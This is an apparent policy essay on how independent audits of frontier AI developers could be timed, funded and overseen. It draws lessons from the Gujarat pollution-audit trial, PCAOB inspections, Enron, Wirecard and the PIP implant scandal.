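Fixed dates are easy to plan and enforce, and a developer can't avoid them by calling a major update minor. But a developer that knows the date can tidy up beforehand, or release a new model the week after. Event triggers close that gap if they include a model's first use inside the company as well as its public release.

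Only continuous monitoring is fast enough to catch a filter soon after someone switches it off. Suppose an update makes a safeguard fail on 1% of requests. A monitor that sends 300 varied test requests a day has about a 95% chance of catching this within a day, because the chance that none of the 300 triggers the failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone still has to interview staff to find out whether managers have started to overrule the safety team, because automated requests can't reveal that. Interviewing once or twice a year may be often enough.

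A regime can combine the three approaches. If it could use only one, event triggers seem best for dangerous capabilities, since most large jumps come with new models. Fixed dates should still serve as a backstop in case nobody reports an event.

### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when they no longer hold. For the 3,000 blocked requests, such a finding might read:

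> With its safeguards on, version 4.1 of the model blocked all 3,000 requests in the December 2026 test. This finding lapses on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the developer materially changes the model, its filters or its tools, or if anyone demonstrates a reliable way to bypass the safeguards.

The expiry date accounts for gradual changes that nobody reports, such as attackers getting better. The auditor can check the other conditions by comparing the running system with a record of the audited version and by following published attacks. A lapsed finding means that the model has no current verdict, not that it failed. Anyone relying on the old verdict needs to be told.

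Companies with a security certificate already have to keep their controls working between audits, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if they change in ways that break its terms. AI developers update their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

If the threshold is too low, developers will have a reason to put off security fixes, because they would lose a verdict with each one. An auditor could let urgent fixes go out at once, mark the finding as under review, and recheck the affected safeguards within days. If the threshold is too high, a developer could stay below it indefinitely by making small updates. Ten updates that each raise a capability by 10% multiply it by 2.6, so auditors should compare each new version with the last one they examined, not with the previous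 one.

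## Who may assess: independence, competence and payment

Auditors have to judge how hard to attack a safeguard and whether ten small updates add up to a large one. Two people can reach different answers from the same evidence, so it matters who they are and who pays them. In September 2026, large AI companies joined a White House accord that calls on them to bring in outside assessors. The accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Desai pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). (Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them.)

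### What independence consists of

"Independent" is too vague to check, so it is easier to ask who owns shares in the developer, how much the developer pays the assessor, what else the assessor sells, where its staff have worked, who chose it, who set the scope, and who can block publication.

An assessor who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad finding delays a release. This is a common problem in AI because many experts hold shares from earlier jobs and can't easily sell them while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They leave open how to treat people who own a small piece of a developer through an index fund.

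Fees can bias a finding even if they don't depend on the result, because the assessor may want to be hired again. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, for equal fees, would get 20% from each, so it would need other kinds of clients or a looser limit.

Selling other services to the same client adds to the problem. A firm that helped design a safeguard would be checking its own work, and one that hopes to sell consulting has more to lose than the audit fee, as Enron's auditor did. Staff who move between the assessor and the company can also be biased. A former company employee may share its assumptions about which risks are serious, and an assessor who hopes to work there has a reason to soften criticism.

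A developer that chooses its own assessor can look for a lenient one. Assessors known for leniency get more business, even without bribes. Controlling the scope of the audit is a subtler way to influence the result, because every sentence in the report can still be true. HireVue's auditors, for example, could report honestly on the one assessment whose documents they had reviewed.

Letting companies veto publication biases what the public sees, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose audits of ten developers find serious faults at five, and four of those five suppress their reports. The public then sees six reports, five of them clean, and might conclude that 83% of developers have no serious faults when the true figure is 50%.

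Shareholdings and job histories could go on a public register. The contract usually shows who chose the assessor, who set the scope and who could block the report, but most contracts are confidential. Some developers don't even name their assessors. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, and standard published terms would let readers check the rest.

### The Gujarat trial

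The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had sensible rules. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

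Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
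- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

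Near the end of the trial, the colleges re-measured a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

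The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the trial just attracted more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at the plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules contributed to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

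The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for these plants, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

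The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, the rewards for leniency would weaken the effect of re-checks. There is weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. But nobody randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

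A regulator who copied only the central payment, or only the random assignment, would therefore go beyond the evidence. The old system is also a warning for AI, because it already had two safeguards that many AI proposals rely on, certified auditors and limits on how long they could stay with a plant.

Pollution is easier to re-check than most of what an AI auditor examines. A second team could rerun a sample of hacking tests on the same version of a model and compare the results. A judgement that managers take safety seriously would be harder to re-check, because two honest auditors might disagree. Re-checks and accuracy bonuses therefore seem better suited to tests of models than to reviews of how companies make decisions.

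### Who pays, who returns and who has training

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied a much larger set of audits, but without an experiment. It covered nearly 17,000 inspections in which one large auditing company checked working conditions at multinational firms' supplier factories in 66 countries. Inspectors reported an average of 6.5 violations per inspection.

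Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the multinational buyer did. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported about 7% more.

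These comparisons use inspections of the same factory, so they don't merely reflect some factories being worse than others. But nobody re-measured conditions afterward, which the colleges did in Gujarat. A team that reports more violations has probably found more of the real ones, though it could also be fussier.

The 8% effect of payment is small compared with the amount of false reporting in Gujarat. The two studies measure different things, but one possible reason for the gap is that the multinational buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so the factories probably had less power to choose their auditors. If so, letting a company choose and dismiss its auditor may do more harm than having it pay the auditor.

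### Ways to fund and select AI assessors

| Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Needs no new institution | The assessor may fear losing the client |
| A levy on all developers | An independent fund | No company can dismiss its assessor | The industry may control the fund |
| An insurer | The insurer | Underestimating a risk costs the insurer money | Harms outside the policy don't matter to it |
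| Donors | The assessor, if the developer agrees | No company money | Unpredictable, and donors influence priorities |
| The state | A regulator or government institute | Can come with legal powers | Political pressure and budget cuts |

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a levy of 0.05% of each leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company by its estimate. The money would go into a common fund run by a nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an audit at the second of the four assurance levels at $1 million or more, so even the smallest contribution would buy up to ten.

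Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. That would raise money quickly, but because contributions would be voluntary, a company could stop paying if it disliked a finding. The contributors could also share an interest in lenient assessors, even if none could pick its own. The levy would need to be compulsory, and people outside the industry would need to control the fund.

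Insurers look like natural customers for honest assessments because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Koivula and Tlaie point out, though, that AI could cause losses in many places at once, which makes it much harder to insure than cars. Insurers also have little reason to care about harms that nobody can sue over, so relying on them to demand honest assessments requires strong liability law.

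In January, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any one model because there was so little evidence, and asked for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The companies' December plan to hire their own auditors conflicts with that request. A compulsory levy, with an outside body assigning the assessors, comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Gujarat was only one trial in a very different industry, but nobody has comparable evidence for letting developers choose their assessors.

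### The terms of the leading evaluators

METR is funded mostly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. It also refuses donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

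Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally charges its clients the market rate because, as *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues, evaluators deserve fair pay. It refuses fees that depend on results, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the work. These rules address the obvious conflicts of interest, but Apollo still has an incentive to please its clients, who can hire a different evaluator next time.

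Evaluators can also become dependent on donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI mostly measures trends and runs benchmarks, so a developer can't cut off its funding, but losing one donor could hurt it badly.

An evaluator that refuses company money still depends on companies for access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence for a joint pilot. The companies could decide which of that evidence was made public. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

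METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about how METR's need for good working relationships with the companies affected the work. METR gave the companies the option of leaving the pilot silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim. The companies also removed some supporting details, and the report does not mark every gap.

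METR deserves credit for admitting this, since few readers could have found out otherwise. The admission is strong evidence that an assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. A company's option to leave silently is especially worrying because it works like a veto, and the public might never learn that the company had taken part and withdrawn. A legal right of access would probably do more for METR's independence than any further restriction on its donors.

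### Private assessors or government institutes

Proposals in 2026 differ on whether assessors should be private. CDT describes a range from competing private firms, through a single semi-independent testing body, to a government office whose approval is required before a model is released.

Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private assessors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. Several assessors may also try different methods and catch what others miss. But competition rewards rigour only if the customer wants it. If the customer is a developer hoping for a clean report, more competition could make audits worse, as it seems to have done in Gujarat.

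Britain shows that a government can hire the right people, which is often doubted. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR and Apollo together had between 36 and 70 staff. This depends on what a government is willing to spend, however, and the American centre has far fewer resources than the British one. Government testers also run short of time, computing power, access and expertise, and AISI describes a paper by France's institute on what to prioritise when these are limited.

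A government institute has no client to lose, and it may know things about nuclear or biological weapons that no private firm should know. A legislature can also give it the power to demand evidence. Without that power, it needs a developer's consent, much as METR does. Governments have conflicts of interest too, since many want their national AI companies to succeed and some are large customers. They tend to publish little about their tests, although Britain publishes more than most.

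Government and private assessment already overlap. METR receives British public money, and the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science call third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI. Governments could reasonably run the tests that need secret knowledge and leave most of the rest to private assessors, as long as the developer chooses neither. This would still leave a gap in China. As of January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that a third party had tested before release.

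### The skills an audit needs

To audit how well a developer protects its newest model, a team needs one person who can draw out a model's full abilities, another who can break into a company's network, and a third who can tell whether an approval record is genuine and knows what to ask the manager who signed it. If the audit covers biological weapons, the team also needs a biologist.

Hardly anyone has the skills to carry out every part of an AI assessment. Desai divides the field into technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background is enough on its own. An accounting firm might confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without noticing that the test was too easy, and a skilled red-teamer might get past a model's safeguards without checking who approved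 its release.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with specialists, and that one lead auditor be responsible for the overall conclusion. The lead has to look for gaps between the specialists' work. For example, a conventional security firm may check whether someone could steal the model but not whether someone could tamper with its training data.

In January, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at the main nonprofits and government institutes. A rough calculation suggests that this could be enough for regular reviews. METR's autumn review of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question. If twelve developers each had two reviews of that size a year for each of four kinds of harm, the 96 reviews would take about 2,600 person-weeks a year, or fewer than 60 people working full-time.

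The calculation is too optimistic, because METR's review didn't include attacks on safeguards or tests of unreleased models. Many of the few hundred people also do research, and METR has said its top priority is developing the science of evaluation, ahead of carrying out evaluations itself. Their skills also differ, so a surplus of cyber testers wouldn't help with a shortage of biologists. Still, judging by the numbers, the bottleneck seems to be particular skills more than the total number of people.

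Training could widen the pool of competent assessors fairly quickly. In Short and colleagues' supply-chain study, auditors who had taken courses in auditing reported more violations, while those with postgraduate degrees did not. If AI is similar, a regime might do better to train capable engineers in audit methods than to require advanced degrees. The study covered factories, though, and an auditor can learn to spot a locked fire exit much faster than anyone can learn to test a frontier model.

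### Expertise and distance

Assessors and developers compete for many of the same people. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has explained that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments means hiring people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Assessors who can't match those salaries may lose their best staff to the companies they assess.

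Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between AI developers and auditors, reduce this conflict. But models are improving so fast that an engineer who had to wait two years before auditing a former employer might have badly outdated knowledge. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. For example, a recent employee could explain how a monitoring system works while somebody else decides whether it is good enough.

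There is a risk that the lead will sign whatever the former insider concludes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. This won't help much unless the lead has enough technical skill to understand the work and challenge the insider.

Assessors also grow familiar with a developer's staff during the work. The METR team working inside Anthropic, for example, will probably make friends there. In the supply-chain study, audit teams with even one returning auditor recorded 4% fewer violations. A drop of that size seems acceptable in AI, where a new team might need months to learn how a developer's systems fit together. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator assign each auditor for longer than a year. A fixed term of perhaps three years,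 which neither the developer nor the assessor could extend, would leave time to learn the systems without giving the assessor a renewal to hope for.

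## Who checks the assessors

Fixed terms, personal signatures and limits on shareholdings help only if somebody checks that assessors comply with them. In most audit regimes, a separate body does this. It decides who may act as assessors, inspects a share of their audits, and can punish or remove them.

### Admission, inspection and removal

The least demanding way to admit assessors is registration, as in California's registry for AI auditors. It gives the authorities a list of whom to inspect, but it keeps out few bad assessors. Accreditation tests competence and impartiality, so it can exclude a firm that has no security expert or that sells consulting to the companies it audits, though it can't detect a good firm that lowers its standards later.

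Inspection can. An inspector who reads the file from a finished audit can see whether the assessor skipped a step or drew a conclusion from thin evidence. But a file can be complete and false, so it is safer to repeat some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Suppose an assessor invents five of its fifty test results, and an inspector reruns ten of the fifty at random. The chance that the inspector picks none of the invented ones is

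(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31

so the inspector has about a 69% chance of picking at least one. With only five reruns, the chance falls to 42%.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat AI audits. They also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A regime would have to require developers to keep each audited version of a model, with its tools and safeguards, available until these checks are finished.

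Sanctions give assessors a reason to care about being caught, though they don't detect bad work. Regulators need mild sanctions as well as severe ones, because if they can only take away a licence, they may hesitate to punish a firm that many companies depend on.

### How national accreditation works

Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or the Standards Council of Canada. A certifier applies to it for permission to do a defined kind of work. The accreditation body examines the certifier's procedures and staff qualifications, then watches the certifier's auditors work with a real client, a step called witnessing. It repeats these checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that buyers in one country can rely on certificates from another.

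Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. The American accreditation body ANAB lists ISO/IEC 42006 in its publication *ISO/IEC 42001* among the documents it uses to assess applicants.

The final draft from ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. A certifier must define what its people need to know to choose the audit team, do the audit and decide whether to grant the certificate, though no one person needs to know everything if the group does. It also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. The published edition from ISO (2025)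 includes a mandatory annex on audit time, which should make it harder to win clients by offering very quick audits.

The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes the pilot that the council had run beforehand. One lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general, so riskier uses of AI need additional criteria that auditors can test, as forestry and food safety schemes have. Accreditation can therefore confirm that a certifier knows how to apply a standard, but it can't fill gaps in the standard.

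### Enron and the end of peer review

Until 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other's work, and a five-member Public Oversight Board supervised the reviews. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes the board as largely funded by the profession, without legal authority, and reliant on the firms' voluntary cooperation.

Enron, the seventh-largest company in the United States, restated its earnings in late 2001 and went bankrupt about six weeks later. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit, and Andersen had helped design some of the work it then audited.

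Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its audit of Enron, and in March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the firm for obstructing justice. A jury convicted it, and it gave up its licences. Within months the firm, which had employed 85,000 people, was closing. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

Between 1997 and mid-2002, about 10% of listed American companies, Enron among them, announced at least one restatement because of accounting irregularities. Congress was slow to agree on a remedy until the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 to overstating its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate then passed its reform bill 97 to 0, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act became law on July 30.

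The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees it. To win votes, the bill's sponsors agreed to keep parts of the inspection reports confidential and to keep disciplinary cases secret until a firm had exhausted its appeals to the SEC. As the SEC Historical Society points out, the secrecy of disciplinary cases gives firms a reason to litigate, because they can postpone bad publicity for years.

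### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a review of 64 of Deloitte's audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors chose 48 because of signs of risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Inspectors reviewed only some areas of each audit, usually the most complex or error-prone.

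The reviewers found serious deficiencies in three of the 64 audits, meaning that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the report. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. It had also tested too small a sample of revenue elsewhere in the same audit.

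A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong. None of the three cases led to a corrected set of accounts or a withdrawn opinion. The inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they have only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to its managers or books.

The 5% deficiency rate also can't be applied to all of Deloitte's audits, because the inspectors favored audits they thought more likely to have problems. The 12 audits selected at random are a better guide to the overall rate, and none of them had a serious deficiency. The formula used for clean test results gives a 95% upper limit of about 22% on the rate of serious deficiencies. Including the 12 clean random selections from 2024 lowers the limit to about 12%, if the underlying rate was the same in both years. Both limits cover only deficiencies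 that such a partial inspection would find.

### Are the audits getting better?

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the rates that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms, by inspection year.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
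| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| *Big Four combined* | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its inspection result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. It estimates the odds of such a large fall in the Big Four's combined deficiency rate happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

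The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the result could reflect better audits, softer inspections or an easier selection of audits. The PCAOB warns that its results may not be comparable between years because the selection changes.

CLS Blue Sky Blog also described the timing of the reports as odd. In 2025, the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day, but in 2026 it spread the dates over nine weeks. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Successful challenges might explain both the delays and the low rates. The law keeps these challenges confidential, so the blog acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

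The PCAOB's recent history makes the suspicion reasonable. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shed staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the financial penalties the board imposed fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million.

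The PCAOB's new board has proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August, it was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The PCAOB is still a large regulator. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) describes plans to find audit failures faster and to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI regulator with the same enforcement priority would often act too late, because a careless audit of a model's safeguards is dangerous before anyone can demonstrate damage.

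### Wirecard, where several overseers were watching

Germany had a full set of regulators when Wirecard, a payments company in the country's main share index, collapsed in June 2020. Its balance sheet included €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in trustee accounts in the Philippines and probably never existed. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard, and had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money the bank was said to be holding.

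Journalists and investors had raised doubts about Wirecard long before it collapsed. In early 2019 the financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from opening new bets against Wirecard's shares, then filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported on the company. It also asked a small private panel to examine Wirecard's accounts, but the panel had not finished when the company collapsed about sixteen months later.

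A separate body, APAS, oversaw the auditors. Its head lost the job after admitting to trading in Wirecard shares while APAS was looking into EY's work. In 2023, APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients in Germany, such as listed companies.

A better inspection of EY might have criticised it for accepting a trustee's word. But inspectors who see only the auditor's files, like those at the PCAOB, couldn't have asked the bank. Similarly, if an AI developer gave its auditor false computing records, an overseer that checked only whether the auditor had filed them properly wouldn't discover that they were false. An overseer of AI assessors therefore needs the power to get evidence from developers, at least for the audits that it repeats.

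### A certified factory and its implants

In the European Union, private firms called notified bodies assess riskier medical devices before they go on sale. National authorities appoint and supervise these firms. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

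The records could have revealed the fraud, because a company that buys too little medical gel can't be filling all its implants with it. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine devices or business records, or to visit without warning. They had to take further steps only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021, a Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

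An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries a similar risk, because a certifier could follow every rule in ISO/IEC 42006 without discovering that the model in use differs from the one documented.

The EU tightened the medical device rules in 2013 and again with a new regulation in 2017. Experts from other countries and the European Commission now join the national authority in assessing each notified body before its appointment. The authority must also review samples of the body's work. The 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of their devices.

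These changes address what went wrong at PIP fairly directly, though a visit every five years is not very often. But the stricter rules also required notified bodies to get new appointments, and manufacturers had to queue for those that had them. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for many existing devices to as late as 2028 because it feared shortages.

### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a body like the PCAOB for AI. This "auditor of auditors" would set minimum standards for AI auditors, accredit them, and inspect their work. It could fine auditors, withdraw their accreditation, or refer serious cases to the authorities. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay staff more than a government agency could, but governments would have the final say on its standards. Bodies of roughly this kind already exist. FINRA supervises American stockbrokers,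 and NERC sets reliability standards for the electrical grid.

Such a body would take years to establish. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reports on audit quality, at least every three months. The reports would cover whether other auditors could reproduce a result and whether assessments meet AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. This arrangement would be useful, but it looks more like the old Public Oversight Board than the PCAOB, because some of the money would come from the industry and the reviewers would have no legal power. If donors and insurers can pay for the reports without the AI companies, they should.

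Checking the assessors need not cost much. If frontier developers undergo 96 reviews a year, each taking about 27 person-weeks, as in an earlier calculation, repeating one in ten would take about 260 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full-time. Inspections of files, investigations and legal work would add to this, but the total would probably still be far below the PCAOB's budget. It may be harder to find six people who are skilled enough to repeat METR's work and have no ties to METR or the developers.

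An AI overseer should copy the PCAOB's legal powers and its public reports on individual firms, but measure quality differently. It should choose a larger share of audits at random and publish those results separately, so the public can compare years. It should also disclose how many of its inspectors' findings the board removed before publication, and why. If the PCAOB had done both, readers could judge much better whether EY's fall from 28% to 5% was real.

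The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for twelve months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them. It released two such sets of criticisms in September (PCAOB, 2026). Twelve months is too long for AI, because METR's trend implies that models will handle tasks about ten times as long by the end of that period. Three months seems more reasonable, with immediate warnings to developers and governments that rely on the auditor's findings.

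### Who oversees the overseer?

An overseer of auditors presumably needs an overseer too, and so on without end. The PCAOB answers to the SEC, which answers to Congress and to the president, who appoints its members. The events of 2025 and 2026 show that a change near the top can affect every level below it. Adding another body above the SEC wouldn't fix this if the same politicians chose its members.

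Each extra layer also finds fewer faults. Suppose an overseer repeats a random tenth of all audits and detects 70% of the serious faults that the auditors missed in them. It will find only 7% of all the faults the auditors missed. A third layer that checked the overseer in the same way would find well under 1% of them. So most of the benefit of oversight has to come from auditors being more careful because they don't know which audits will be repeated. A third layer is further from the auditors and probably adds little to that effect.

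The chain of assessors checking assessors can end once people with different interests can check the evidence themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors which findings in the PCAOB's draft inspection report were dropped from the final version. The law allows audit firms to answer. An AI regime could give similar rights to insurers and large customers, and let courts and legislatures demand the full files. None of these groups is a reliable check alone, but a government or company would find it hard to capture all of them.

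### Few assessors or many

Licensing rules can keep out small assessors, including some of the best. A large professional firm can spread the costs of accreditation, insurance and record-keeping over thousands of clients, but small evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can't. The insurance rule in ISO/IEC 42006 would be especially hard on them if a regulator copied it for frontier audits, because coverage proportional to a leading developer's revenue could cost more than the audit. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could owe damages far beyond their fees.

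One proposal is tiered accreditation with separate endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. A small group of biologists could then qualify for biological work without having to audit a whole company. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical tasks under an accredited lead. The proposal also includes legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, drafted so that victims still have someone to sue.

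Having too few firms is also a problem, because it makes it hard to remove one. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market, and there was a fifth firm of that size until Andersen collapsed. After Wirecard, APAS stopped EY from taking on new clients but let it keep existing ones. If only three organisations could audit AI models for biological risks, closing one might leave some models unaudited. Regulators could avoid this by suspending an assessor from one kind of work or barring the individuals responsible, and by arranging in advance for another assessor to take over.

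BDO and Grant Thornton had much higher deficiency rates than the Big Four in all three years, so smaller firms aren't automatically better. Regulators should therefore make it easier for new auditors to enter the market without lowering the standard of the work. The European experience with medical devices suggests phasing in strict requirements before audits become compulsory. Otherwise companies will wait in a queue or press for a later deadline.

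### When a licence becomes a badge

Assessors and their clients have an incentive to advertise accreditation. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier with "triple accreditation" for ISO/IEC 42001, from American, British and Dutch bodies. This helps customers in several countries recognise its certificates, but because the three accreditations are against much the same standards, they don't necessarily make its audits more thorough than one would.

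An auditor can also keep its licence despite doing a lot of bad work. In 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 25 of the 29 BDO audits it inspected, and BDO went on auditing public companies. The PCAOB may have been right to let it continue, since BDO's deficiency rate has fallen by more than half. But a client who knew only that BDO was registered with the PCAOB would have known very little about the quality of its audits.

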